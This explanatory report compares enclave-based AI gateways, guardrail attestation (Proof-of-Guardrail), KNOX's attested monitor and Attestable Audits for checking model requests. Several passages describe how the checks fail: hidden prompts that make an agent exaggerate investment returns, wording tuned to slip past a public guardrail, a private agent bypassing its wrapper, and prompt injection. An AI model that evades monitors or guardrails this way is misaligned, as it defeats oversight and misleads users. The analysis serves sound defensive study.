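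Wang and Tian give an example in which a request must start on route A and may switch to route B only after a retriable failure at A, such as a timeout.

| What happened | Accepted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeded | Yes | A is a permitted start |
| A timed out, then B succeeded | Yes | A timeout allows the switch |
| B succeeded and nobody tried A | No | The request may not start on B |
| A failed in a way that doesn't allow a retry, then B succeeded | No | This failure doesn't allow the switch |
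| A timed out, then B's model answered at a different address | No | The address isn't the agreed one |

A simple list of approved providers would accept the third and fourth rows, because A and B are both on the list.

The broker can still influence the choice because it controls the network around the enclave. If B is cheaper for the broker, the broker can delay traffic to A until the connection times out, and the contract then allows B. The receipt will record each timeout, so the hospital might become suspicious if timeouts happen often.

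Once the model has started to answer, the enclave no longer allows a switch to another model, so the gateway cannot join parts of two models' answers. If the connection breaks during the answer, the request fails and the hospital gets no receipt.

### What the receipt records

After a successful answer, the enclave signs a receipt that lists every attempt and its outcome, the provider's token counts, the expected charge, and the length and hash of the answer. The hospital's software verifies the signature against the key in the attestation report. It then checks that the contract allowed the route, the answer it received matches the hash, and the charge is right.

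The charge in dollars is

[*r*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − *n*ₖ) + *r*ₖ*n*ₖ + *r*ₒ*n*ₒ] / 1,000,000,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of input tokens, *n*ₖ is how many of those the provider had cached, and *n*ₒ is the number of output tokens. Each *r* is the corresponding price per million tokens. Suppose a note has 10,000 input tokens, 4,000 of them cached, and the summary has 500. At prices of $2, $0.50 and $10, the charge is 1.9 cents. An extra 60,000 uncached input tokens, the largest surplus that Wu and colleagues found, would raise it to 13.9 cents. With this design, the broker can't add such a surplus, because the enclave builds the request and takes the token counts directly from the provider's response.

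In one test, Wang and Tian deleted a failed attempt from a request's routing history. The request had failed on its first route and then succeeded on a permitted fallback. The client's verifier rejected the edited history because it began on a route where the request wasn't allowed to start. The answer had already reached the client, so the check exposed the false record but didn't block the response.

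Receipts can also leak information. The broker stores them, and each one contains a hash of the request. The broker can't reverse the hash, but it can test guesses against it. If the hospital's notes follow a fixed template and the broker knows everything except the diagnosis, it can hash the request with each likely diagnosis until one matches. Wang and Tian acknowledge this weakness and limit their confidentiality claim accordingly.

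### Software speed and the Nitro prototype

Wang and Tian measured the speed of their software on a single Apple computer, with a simulated provider and no enclave. When they sent one request at a time, the protected gateway added 0.442 milliseconds over an ordinary one at the 95th percentile. With 32 simultaneous requests, the 95th-percentile delay was 4.2 milliseconds for the protected gateway and 2.7 for the ordinary one. Peak throughput fell by about a fifth, from 13,500 to 10,650 requests per second.

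In a separate test, the team ran the gateway in a Nitro enclave and completed 30 live requests to a model recorded as gpt-5.5. At the 95th percentile, checking the attestation took 4.8 milliseconds and setting up the encrypted session took 4.0 milliseconds. Both steps happen once per session. The test showed that attestation, encryption and receipts worked together in an enclave. It didn't exercise the fallback rules, because each of the 30 contracts allowed only one route. The team tested those rules outside the enclave, with simulated failures.

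The 0.442-millisecond figure can't be compared with AEGIS's 5.7 milliseconds, which is a median that includes the time spent moving data in and out of a real enclave.

### Small code or more control

| | AEGIS | Wang and Tian's gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks inside the enclave | Forwarding messages to fixed destinations | Applying contracts, building requests, storing provider credentials, calculating charges and signing receipts |
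| Tasks outside | Authentication, account selection, credential storage and billing | Authentication, quotas, choice of enclave and storage of receipts |
| Who chooses the provider | The host, from a fixed list | The enclave, within both parties' rules |
| Adding a destination | Changes the measurement | Needs a new signed policy, and a contract that allows it |
| Changes to the request | None | Adapts it to the chosen provider |
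| Content checks | None | None |

Xie and colleagues kept AEGIS simple so that attestation would have a clear meaning. If the approved relay can only forward messages unchanged, a valid report shows the hospital that its exact request will reach the provider. The hospital would also have to trust the rewriting if the approved code rewrote requests. Wang and Tian partly address this by having the client repeat the rewriting for the first route and compare hashes. But the same enclave signs the hash, so someone still has to check that its code reports the hash accurately.

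Their gateway needs more trusted code, because it has to interpret contracts, parse each provider's format and calculate prices. In return, the broker can change its routes or prices without changing the measured image, so the hospital doesn't have to review the source code again.

The broker also benefits, because an enclave can protect the provider credentials. AEGIS leaves them on the host, where an intruder could steal them. In Wang and Tian's design, the owner of the credentials encrypts them for the enclave, which keeps them only in memory. After a restart, the owner has to check the new enclave and upload them again.

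Neither gateway removes patients' names, because Wang and Tian's rules cover only routes and prices. The hospital would need to remove the names before sending the note, or the broker would have to add a filter to the enclave.

### Checking before sending and checking afterwards

The hospital needs to verify the gateway before it sends a note, because if the gateway is running the wrong code, the operator may already have a copy by the time the hospital finds out. Xie and colleagues criticise OpenGradient's gateway because its users verify signed responses after the gateway has received their plaintext. They also argue that users who have to perform several checks by hand may skip one and still believe they are protected. The AEGIS sidecar performs the checks automatically and won't release a note without them.

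Checking afterwards is also risky for an agent that acts on a response while it is still arriving, because the agent might run a malicious command before the final signature shows that the response was changed. AEGIS protects each piece of the response as it arrives. Wang and Tian's gateway does too, but its receipt comes only at the end, so they advise applications to wait for the receipt before taking any irreversible step that depends on the complete answer.

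A receipt is still useful because, unlike an advance check, it can record facts that don't exist until the request is finished, such as which route succeeded and how many tokens the provider counted. The hospital can also keep the receipt and show it to an auditor or use it in a billing dispute. An AEGIS session leaves no such signed evidence, although Xie and colleagues say a deployment could add receipts.

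A receipt provides no information beyond the statement its issuer signed. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed records of model requests and responses, which can prove that a trusted issuer linked a particular answer to a particular request. If the client accepts a signed change to the answer, the record doesn't prove that the change was correct or reasonable. The broker can also withhold a receipt. In Wang and Tian's design, the hospital then knows that the request is unconfirmed but can't find out what happened.

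Phala's *Private AI Gateway* (2026) describes a commercial product that combines both kinds of check. The client verifies the gateway's attestation report and uses a key from it to encrypt the sensitive parts of the request, though routing and billing details can stay readable. The gateway verifies the model provider before forwarding anything, and stops if the required evidence is missing. Afterwards, it signs a receipt containing the selected route, the result of the provider check, and hashes of the request and response. Phala is describing its own product and gives no test results.

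### The provider still reads the note

In both prototypes, the provider receives the note in plaintext. It can keep a copy, run a cheaper model than the hospital requested, or report too many tokens. The enclave will still deliver the answer faithfully, and Wang and Tian's receipt will show that the answer arrived unchanged and that the charge matches the provider's token count. The receipt names the model the gateway requested, which may not be the model that ran.

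The provider may also be another gateway. One of the three services that Xie and colleagues connected to AEGIS was OpenRouter, which resells access to other companies' models. AEGIS protects a note until it reaches OpenRouter, which then handles it in plaintext. Whether an enclave gateway makes a request private therefore depends on which destinations are in the gateway's image.

AEGIS identifies a provider by its web certificate, as a browser does. The certificate shows that the enclave has reached the right company's address, but not what software is running there. AEGIS does not yet check the attestation of a provider's own enclave, which Xie and colleagues leave to future work.

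## Can hardware prove that a policy check was applied to a response?

Hardware can prove that a specific check ran before a service released a particular response, but not that the check's result was correct. If a broker added a filter for patients' names to its enclave gateway, and the enclave signed a report for every note, a hospital using the gateway could verify that the filter had processed each note, but the filter might still have missed a name.

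### A public guardrail around a private agent

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, look at AI agents that developers offer to the public. A developer may advertise a guardrail and then switch it off or misconfigure it. Users can't inspect the agent, because its prompts and settings are the developer's trade secrets. Sahara AI's project page, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describes a fictional company whose investment assistant is supposedly fact-checked. The fact-checker is off, and a hidden prompt tells the model to exaggerate the returns on the company's own shares.

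Proof-of-Guardrail keeps the agent private but makes the guardrail public:

1. The developer publishes a wrapper program that contains the guardrail and its settings, and loads it into an enclave. The hardware measures it.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the same enclave. The measurement doesn't cover the agent, so users learn nothing about it.
3. When a user sends a message, the wrapper runs the agent and applies the guardrail to its inputs, tool calls and outputs.
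4. The enclave obtains an attestation report that contains the measurement *m* and a hash of the message *x* and the response *r*:

*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

5. The user checks that the signature traces back to the hardware's maker, that *m* matches the published wrapper, and that *d* matches the conversation.

Showing that a guardrail processed *r* takes the wrapper's source code and the measurement as well as the hash *d*. The source code, which anyone can read, shows that the wrapper requests a report only for a response the guardrail has processed. The measurement shows that this program is the one running. Together they imply that the guardrail processed *r*, as long as nothing else in the enclave can interfere with the wrapper.

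The prototype runs OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an AWS Nitro Enclave. The wrapper starts a small server that stands in for the language model. OpenClaw has no other model to call, so everything that passes between the agent and a model goes through this server, which applies the guardrail. The server holds back each response until it is complete, because a complete response is easier to check.

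Proof-of-Guardrail doesn't hide the conversation from the developer. Jin and colleagues assume that the developer relays the messages anyway, for instance through a social media account. A hospital would also need the kind of encrypted channel that AEGIS provides.

### Tampering tests, delay and price

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation report in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. The user's checks caught every change, as expected, because each change alters a hash or invalidates a signature. The tests show that the prototype implements the design correctly, but they did not include attempts to fool the guardrail or attack the wrapper from inside the enclave.

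The team measured delay with two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 is a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, and Loki extracts factual claims from a response and checks them by searching the web.

| Task | In the enclave | Without an enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Response, safety test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
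| Response, factuality test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Producing the attestation report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took the user 5 milliseconds. Jin and colleagues attribute the 25–38% overhead to encryption and to the proxies that carry network traffic in and out of the enclave. The individual timings varied a lot, so these percentages are approximate. A person chatting with an agent would probably accept an extra second.

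The hourly price rose by a factor of 18.5, from $0.0104 for Amazon's t3.micro machine to $0.192 for an m5.xlarge. The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to hold the whole guardrail, its supporting software and a Linux kernel in memory. But the ratio is high mainly because the t3.micro is so cheap. The difference is about 18 cents an hour, or roughly $130 a month. A service that already needed a larger machine would see a much smaller relative increase.

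### Model calls that leave the enclave

All the model calls in these tests went to outside services. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the wrapper reached Llama Guard 3 through the reseller OpenRouter. The measured code therefore contained instructions to send text to a classifier and act on its verdict, but not the classifier itself.

A valid report then shows that the wrapper asked for a verdict. The user still has to trust OpenRouter, and whoever runs the model behind it, to use the real Llama Guard 3. Either company could substitute a weaker classifier or return "safe" every time, and the user's checks would still pass. Jin and colleagues note that the wrapper can use TLS and require a particular certificate, which proves that it reached the genuine service, but they leave users to decide whether to trust that service.

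The hospital could avoid this problem if the filter used only simple rules, such as patterns that match patient numbers, because these could run entirely inside the wrapper. But recognising names in free text usually requires a model, which would also have to run in an enclave.

### Why a proven check can still pass unsafe content

Jin and colleagues also measured how often their guardrails were right.

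| Guardrail | Bad content caught | Bad content missed | Good content wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (unsafe content) | 54% | 46% | 11% |
| Loki (false claims) | 81% | 19% | 39% |

Llama Guard 3 would let through about 46 of every 100 unsafe items, each with a valid proof that the guardrail had run.

How worrying this is depends on how much unsafe content there is to begin with. If *p* is the share of all items that are unsafe, then the unsafe share of the items that pass is

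0.46*p* / [0.46*p* + 0.89(1 − *p*)].

Judging by the reported error rates, about 23% of the test items were unsafe, and the formula implies that 13% of the items that passed were unsafe. If only 2% of all items were unsafe, about 1% of those that passed would be. The proof doesn't change any of these figures. It stops the developer from secretly removing a mediocre guardrail, which is useful, but a user who sees "verified" next to an answer may assume that it guarantees much more. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

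These error rates also come from ordinary test data, and a malicious developer can cause errors more often. The wrapper has to be public so that users can inspect it, so the developer can run a private copy and try different wordings until a misleading answer passes. The developer can then write a secret prompt that makes the agent use that wording. The fictional investment assistant could keep promoting its owner's shares this way, with a valid proof attached to every answer.

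Jin and colleagues suggest that users should accept proofs only for guardrails that researchers have tested and recommended. Most users can't judge a guardrail from its source code, so they would rely on the community's opinion of it. This restriction makes it harder for a developer to choose a weak guardrail, but the developer can still search for weaknesses in a good one.

### Interference from the private agent

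The private agent runs inside the same enclave as the wrapper, and nobody outside has reviewed it. If it can execute commands there, it might get around the guardrail. The prototype includes a separate program that requests an attestation report for whatever text it receives, and the agent could presumably send this program a response that the guardrail had not checked. *ClawGuard*, Jin's announcement of the prototype, therefore bases its assurance on the assumption that nobody can execute arbitrary commands inside the enclave. That is a big assumption for software like OpenClaw, which is designed to carry out tasks with tools.

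The paper's solution is to let the developer add only text prompts to the enclave, not executable code. This would suit only developers whose secret is a prompt rather than a program. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes another option, in which a language model running in an enclave inspects the private code for backdoors and known vulnerabilities and produces a score tied to the code's hash. Users see the score but never the code. However, the inspecting model can make mistakes, as Codex did in the audit test by Xie and colleagues.

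The public demonstration of Proof-of-Guardrail, a bot on the messaging service Telegram, has a more basic weakness because its attestation reports contain a hash of the response but leave out the user's message. A user can verify that the guardrail approved the response, but not which question it answered. A dishonest developer could ask the agent something harmless, obtain a signed "Yes, that's fine", and show it to someone who had asked about a dangerous drug combination. The full design prevents this by hashing both the message and the response.

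Sahara AI also instructs users checking the demonstration to compare only the hash of the application's code. The attestation report contains another hash that covers the whole enclave image, including the Linux kernel. A careful user would check that hash too, since a modified kernel could interfere with an unmodified guardrail.

### KNOX puts the models and the enforcement in enclaves

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that protects the models as well as the software that checks them. They designed it as a regulatory sandbox, an isolated environment in which a company tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up at least one, but doesn't specify the technology. The company wants to keep its model's weights secret, while the regulator wants evidence that doesn't require trusting the company.

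KNOX runs agents on Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100, and divides the work between two models. A planner reads only the user's prompt and decides which tools to use. An executor then carries out the plan and reads outside material such as emails and web pages. The planner never receives this material, which may contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden to hijack the agent.

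Before the executor starts, KNOX turns the plan into an *attested policy manifest*. The manifest lists the expected tool calls in order, the system calls (requests to the operating system) those tools need, the applicable regulations, and stopping conditions such as a time limit. The enclave signs a hash of the manifest together with the prompt, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive version.

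An *attested reference monitor*, named after Anderson's concept, then checks every tool call the executor proposes. If *α* is the proposed call and *e*ⱼ is the call that the manifest expects at step *j*, the monitor requires

H(*α*) = H(*e*ⱼ),

where H is a hash function. A different tool, a different parameter or a call made out of turn produces a mismatch, and the monitor blocks it.

The monitor uses a judging model to decide whether an action complies with a law, because hashes can't determine this. KNOX describes each action to the judge by its sender, recipient, subject, type of information and reason for the transfer. In an example from Duddu and colleagues, a hospital's scheduling agent sends a patient's lab results to an insurer for payment, and US health-privacy law governs the transfer. If only the recipient changed, to a marketing company, a different provision would apply and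 the outcome would change.

KNOX records each proposed call, verdict and result as an entry in an *attested execution graph*. It links the entries in a chain:

*c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *m*ᵢ),

where *m*ᵢ is the hash of entry *i*. Deleting, changing or moving any entry changes the final value of the chain. Another hash covers the graph's shape, which matters when several agents work in parallel. The hardware signs both values in a single attestation report, so a regulator can check a whole run offline, including the calls that the monitor blocked.

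### How well KNOX's monitor worked

Duddu and colleagues tested 13 workloads, ranging from one agent with one task to six agents with six tasks. In some workloads, a single agent finished each task before starting the next, and in others it switched between them. The tasks came from InjecAgent, a benchmark for prompt injection with 40 simulated applications. The tools returned placeholder answers and didn't access real mailboxes or accounts. The team tested three open-weight models as the executor and used Qwen3.5-9B as both planner and judge.

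| Check | How the monitor decides | Violations blocked | Permitted actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned tool calls | Exact comparison | 100% | 100% |
| System calls visible to the monitor | Fixed list | 100% | 100% |
| Stop conditions | Fixed rule | 100% | 100% |
| Regulations, with Llama-3.1-8B as executor | Judging model | 100% | 96% |
| Regulations, with Gemma-3-12B as executor | Judging model | 81.8% | 92.5% |
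| Regulations, with Ministral-3-14B as executor | Judging model | 100% | 90% |

The perfect scores are unsurprising, because an exact comparison catches any difference by design. The monitor also can't detect system calls that a tool makes while running. In a set of 100 cases that included such calls, the monitor alone prevented 74% of violations, and filters in the operating system stopped the rest.

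The judging model let through 18.2% of the unlawful disclosures when Gemma was the executor, and it wrongly blocked between 4 and 10% of the lawful ones across the three executors. The team counted a case only if the executor sent protected information, so these rates may come from fewer cases than the 75 lawful and 75 unlawful ones in the test set. Even so, they contradict the team's claim in its summary that the monitor prevents any deviation across all models.

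A KNOX record is still more informative than a proof that relies on an outside classifier, because it identifies the judge model by a hash of its weights and shows the judge's input and output. A regulator can test the same judge separately or check the record later for wrong verdicts.

KNOX's attestation overhead was under 1% in every test. With all four checks on, it was at most 0.083% for single agents and 0.419% for groups of agents. These figures include building the graph, hashing and signing, but exclude the judging model's running time and the one-time hashing of the weights. They are measured against a system that already runs in an enclave. Recording and signing the checks therefore adds little overhead, but the overhead of the checks themselves is largely unmeasured.

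*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system similar to KNOX that runs agents under a set of policies on AMD SEV-SNP and H100s and keeps tamper-evident logs. Duddu and colleagues say that earlier work on running agents in enclaves included no compliance checks. That seems unfair to Omega, because its policies blocked a range of attacks in a security benchmark, although it doesn't appear to check actions against specific laws.

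### What a KNOX record leaves unproven

The enclave proves that the planner derived the manifest from the prompt, but the planner can misinterpret the prompt, and the monitor will then enforce a manifest based on the wrong plan.

Exact matching is also inflexible. An agent often can't know what it needs to do until it has read something, and the monitor blocks any harmless step that the planner failed to predict. Duddu and colleagues accept this because a regulator can use the share of blocked actions to decide whether the agent is ready for release. Blocked steps would be a much bigger problem for a hospital that relied on the agent every day.

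The attestation report doesn't directly prove that the operating system's filters were on, because KNOX sets up new ones for each prompt after launch. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adding the filters to the measurement in future. Yet they also claim that a regulator can confirm from the record that the kernel blocked forbidden network access. Until the measurement includes the filters, the regulator has to infer this from the measured code, which is supposed to install them.

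Under KNOX's threat model, the server's operating system and hypervisor are hostile, and an attacker can plant instructions in the material the executor reads. The model excludes attacks that require physical access. Duddu and colleagues cite TEE.fail and say that KNOX's guarantees will hold against physical attacks only once manufacturers have built defences.

This exclusion is a problem for a regulatory sandbox, whoever hosts the server. If the company under test hosts it, the company could extract an Intel signing key and sign a record of a run that never happened. If the regulator hosts it, somebody there could use a physical attack to copy the company's weights. A data centre that both sides trust would avoid this conflict, but it would involve another party.

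### Certifying the model instead of the response

A service can also prove that its model passed a safety test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this when the model's owner won't share the weights and the auditor won't share the test. The auditor keeps the test secret because an owner who knew the questions could train the model to answer them.

The model owner and the auditor each check the attestation report of a fresh enclave, then send the enclave their encrypted material. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a transparency log, with a signed statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When the owner later offers the model to users, another enclave loads it and shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match that of the audited model. Each user then receives a signed report that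 links the model, the prompt, the response and the score.

This report proves only that an individual response came from a model with a certain score. It's easy to confuse with Proof-of-Guardrail because both cover individual responses, but here no guardrail has checked the response.

| | What the signed evidence shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | A known guardrail processed this response | The guardrail misses unsafe content |
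| KNOX | A known monitor checked each recorded action against a known plan | The plan or the judging model is wrong |
| Attestable Audits | An audited model produced this response | The model gives a bad answer despite a good score |

The prototype's results illustrate the last row. Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B in a Nitro enclave on three benchmarks, with 500 prompts each. In the toxicity test, 12 of the 500 answers (2.4%) were toxic. A user who received one of those 12 could correctly verify that it came from the audited model.

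To fit the model into the enclave, the team had to compress its weights to 4 bits each. The design lets an owner prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, and then deploy the original based on the compressed model's audit. But auditing the compressed model is a loose substitute for auditing the original. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for an uncompressed version on a GPU, though the two runs also used different context lengths.

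| Set-up | Price per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

Prices given by Schnabl and colleagues suggest that their prototype cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. They report a ratio of 21.7, but that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the same number of cores, the enclave roughly doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger machine. It slowed the model down by only about 10%.

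Most of the expense therefore came from running a language model without a GPU. A broker who ran Llama Guard 3 in a Nitro enclave would have the same problem, since that model also has 8 billion parameters.

Protected GPUs avoid much of this overhead. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Intel TDX and an H100 to produce signed evidence about model evaluations, fine-tuning and chat sessions. The paper reports an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. Like the KNOX figure, this excludes the overhead of running in an enclave, and the design likewise assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware.

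## What happens when the model is in an enclave and the gateway is not?

If only the model runs in an enclave, encryption conflicts with content checks. The hospital can encrypt a note so that only the model's enclave can read it, but then the gateway can't check it for patients' names. If the gateway decrypts the note to check it, the gateway's operator can read what the enclave was meant to hide.

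*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) defines end-to-end encryption to mean that only the sender and the intended recipient may learn anything about a message, including derived facts such as whether it contains a given word. Under this definition, a gateway that filters for names would break the guarantee even if it learned only that a note contains a name.

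In practice, the filter has to run where the note is in plaintext, because filtering encrypted text is too expensive. Homomorphic encryption would let the gateway do it in theory. Knodel and colleagues cite an estimate from Zama, a company that works on the technique, that running an average-sized language model this way costs about $5,000 per word. A name filter could be much smaller, but the cost would still have to fall enormously.

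### A gateway in the hospital's own network

The hospital can run the gateway itself and encrypt each note after the gateway has processed it. Staff send each note to the gateway over the internal network. The gateway checks the sender's account, removes the names and passes the note to a small local program, which verifies the model's enclave and encrypts the note for that enclave. The same program decrypts the answer, so the gateway can check the answer too.

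Cohere, which develops language models, sells the second half of this arrangement. Its Encrypted Vault runs a model on a confidential virtual machine with a protected Nvidia GPU. According to Cohere's *Calling an Encrypted Vault over the API*, customers can't call the vault directly and have to use a proxy that runs in their own environment and sends nothing until the vault has passed attestation. Other software sends ordinary unencrypted requests to the proxy at a local address, so the hospital could presumably put an existing gateway in front of the proxy without changing either program.

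Cohere also offers the proxy as a Python library that encrypts requests inside the application. If the hospital's developers built it into the summarising software, each note would already be encrypted when it left that software, and the hospital's own filter would be unable to read it.

This placement makes the hospital responsible for the most exposed machine. Cohere's *Security Model* lists the customer's environment among the things that must be trustworthy. An intruder there can read every note without attacking an enclave.

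The local program also needs good reference values. Prem, another provider of inference in enclaves, acknowledges that its processor check authenticates the evidence but doesn't yet compare the measurements with an approved release. The hospital would know that it had reached a genuine processor, but not which program was running there. An older product from Edgeless Systems downloaded its reference values from the vendor's server by default, so a vendor that changed the code could have changed the values to match. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a stronger method for AMD machines, in which the proxy installs new reference values only if they carry a signature tied to a public log.

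### A broker's gateway that decrypts and re-encrypts

A broker can terminate the hospital's TLS connection, apply its rules to the decrypted note, verify the model's enclave and re-encrypt the note for the enclave. It can run any content check on the note and the answer, but its administrators can read both.

Cohere offers a hosted version of its proxy that has the same weakness. Cohere keeps this version off by default and restricts it to demonstrations because it "changes the security model by requiring you to trust Cohere with the proxy layer".

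The enclave still protects the note from the cloud company if the broker sends it there, but the hospital can't easily confirm that it does. The broker could pass on evidence from the enclave. If the broker also runs the proxy, the hospital is a third party, and whether it can check that evidence depends on the hardware. Cohere's *Compliance* explains that on Intel TDX, Intel's own verification service signs the result, so a third party can check it later. On AMD SEV-SNP, the proxy signs the result with its own temporary key, and a third party can't verify it afterwards.

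Intel's signature wouldn't prove that the note reached the model in the enclave either. Cohere says the signed token identifies the environment, the policy and the time of the check. That list includes nothing that identifies the note, so a dishonest broker could presumably show the hospital a valid token and send the note to a cheaper model somewhere else.

### A broker's gateway that sees only ciphertext

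A broker can also manage accounts and billing without reading the notes. Tinfoil's *Proxy encrypted requests through your backend* describes how a business can do this with Tinfoil's enclave-hosted models. Applied to the hospital, the steps are:

1. The hospital's software obtains the enclave's attestation evidence, often through the broker, and verifies it. It doesn't matter that the broker carried the evidence, because the software would reject an altered copy.
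2. The software encrypts the body of the request, which contains the note, with the enclave's key. The headers stay readable to the broker. They contain the hospital's credential with the broker, the enclave's address and labels such as the model's name.
3. The broker's gateway checks the credential and the hospital's quota, then replaces the credential with its own Tinfoil key. It also checks that the address belongs to an approved enclave. Without that check, a client could have the gateway send the request, with the key attached, to a server of the client's choosing.
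4. The enclave decrypts the note, runs the model and encrypts the answer. It puts the token counts in a readable header, so the broker can bill the hospital without seeing either text.

A customer could try to cheat by naming a cheap model in the label and an expensive one in the encrypted body. Tinfoil's enclave compares the two and rejects the request if they differ. It skips this check if the label is missing, so a gateway that relies on labels should refuse unlabelled requests.

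The gateway can also limit the length of an answer by setting a header that overrides any limit in the encrypted body. The limit applies to each answer separately. A request for three alternative answers of up to 100 tokens each can produce 300 tokens, so the gateway has to cap the number of alternatives as well. A request that uses web search can exceed that total, because the model runs several times and each run has its own limit.

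In these cases the gateway sets a limit and the enclave applies it. This works because a model's name or a token limit can be sent outside the ciphertext. A filter that removes the patient's name has to read the text itself, so it would have to run at the hospital or inside the enclave.

Microsoft's design for Azure follows a similar pattern. Russinovich (2024), in *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing*, writes that the services for authentication, billing and load balancing handle only encrypted prompts. The design uses IETF's *Oblivious HTTP*, a standard for sending encrypted requests through a relay. Confusingly, the standard calls the component that decrypts requests a "gateway". According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing Preview*, that component runs inside the confidential virtual machine, at the opposite end of the path from a broker.

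An observer can still learn something from labels and traffic. Prem lists routing, size, timing and billing data among the things its gateway handles, and Cohere notes that an observer can see which model a customer calls. If the hospital used a model built for cancer care, an observer could infer something about its patients from the model's label alone.

### What each placement allows

| | Hospital's gateway, before encryption | Broker decrypts and re-encrypts | Broker sees only ciphertext |
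|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees plaintext outside the model's enclave | Hospital | Hospital and broker | Hospital |
| Checks on the input | Any | Any | Account, quota, size, model name and token limits |
| Checks on the output | Any | Any | Token count, cost and timing |
| Hospital's evidence about the model | Attestation that it verifies itself | The broker's word, or a forwarded token | Attestation that it verifies itself |
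| Hospital's evidence about the gateway | Its own inspection | The broker's word | None, but it needs none to keep the note secret |
| Model owner's evidence about the model's enclave | Attestation before it releases the weights' key | The same | The same |
| Model owner's evidence about content checks | The hospital's word | The broker's word | None, as the gateway makes no such checks |

The hospital could combine two of these placements. Its own gateway would remove the names and encrypt the note, and a broker that receives only ciphertext would handle accounts and payment. If a note later leaked, the broker could point out that it never had the key.

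That combination suits a check that protects the hospital, because the hospital has good reason to run its own filter. But a model owner that wants to stop the hospital from misusing the model can't rely on a filter the hospital could switch off, and a broker that sees only ciphertext can't inspect the requests. The owner would have to put the filter in the model's enclave or accept a broker that reads the notes. The broker has the same problem if it wants to block material that could get its accounts closed.

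### What an attested model shows about the path before it

The model's enclave can produce the same attestation report in all three placements, because its measurement normally doesn't depend on what is in front of it. The hospital can tell the placements apart only by knowing where its note was encrypted and who checked the report.

If the hospital's own software verified the enclave and encrypted the note, the attestation report provides considerable evidence about the path the note took. For example, Cohere's proxy confirms that the encryption key belongs to the attested enclave, so everything between the proxy and the enclave, including Cohere's load balancer, carries only ciphertext.

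If the gateway, rather than the customer, encrypts the prompt, the attestation report provides almost no evidence of what happened to the prompt before encryption. The gateway may have kept a copy, skipped its filter or changed the text. It could also change the answer after decrypting it. Cohere's Python library gives the customer an attestation certificate with every response, but the certificate describes the environment that served the response, not the software in front of it.

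Phala, which sells an attested gateway and so has an interest in the argument, says that checking an endpoint proves only that a program looked correct at a specific moment, and that customers also need to know which route served their request. That criticism is fair when a broker chooses among several models, but matters much less if the hospital has encrypted the note for one enclave it verified itself.

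### How to stop requests from going round the gateway

A separate gateway enforces nothing if users can reach the model without it. Something else on the path must therefore provide the complete mediation that Anderson requires. Several methods can do this, but some depend on the good behaviour of the host operator, which here is the cloud company that runs the model's machine.

**Network rules.** The hospital's firewall can block all connections to the model except the gateway's, and the model's machine can accept connections only from the gateway's address. GitLab, which lets customers connect its software-development platform to models they host themselves, suggests limiting access to trusted addresses this way. The cloud company can't change the hospital's firewall, but it can change any rule on its own network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic tell designers to assume an attacker controls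 all the network resources around the enclave. Nvidia also expects applications to secure their own connections.

Network rules can conflict with attestation. Tinfoil's Go and Rust clients verify the enclave directly and send only the requests through the gateway. A firewall that blocked all direct contact with the enclave would break these clients. The main thing stopping them from bypassing the gateway is that they lack a Tinfoil key.

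PayPal and Tinfoil both give the credential only to the gateway. This stops ordinary users from bypassing the gateway, but anyone who copies the credential can still do so. The protection also depends on where the provider checks the credential. In Microsoft's design, an untrusted service outside the enclave handles authentication. Whoever controls such a service could accept a request that never passed through the gateway, unless the enclave made its own check.

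In a stronger design, the enclave would accept only requests signed by the gateway. This design is an inference from how measurement works, not a description of a product. The gateway's public key would be part of the enclave's measured image, so the host operator couldn't replace it without changing the measurement. The signature would cover the encrypted note, the labels and a nonce.

Signing the labels would fix a weakness in gateways that see only ciphertext. Tinfoil notes that only TLS protects the headers. If another system terminated the TLS connection between the gateway and the enclave, it could raise a token limit, and a signature would expose the change.

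Answers need the same treatment if the gateway has to check them. The enclave would encrypt each answer with the gateway's key, so the user couldn't read it until the gateway released it. This works only if the gateway is allowed to see plaintext.

The model owner can use conditional key release to make sure that nobody runs its model without the signature check. Its key service would release the decryption key for the weights only to an enclave whose measured settings name the approved gateway. An enclave set to accept requests from anyone would not get the key.

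Anyone who can edit the key service's policy can remove the condition. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights.

| Method | Could the host operator undo it? |
|---|---|
| Firewall at the hospital | No, though the hospital's own administrators could |
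| Firewall at the model's machine | Yes |
| Credential checked outside the enclave | Yes, if it runs the checking service |
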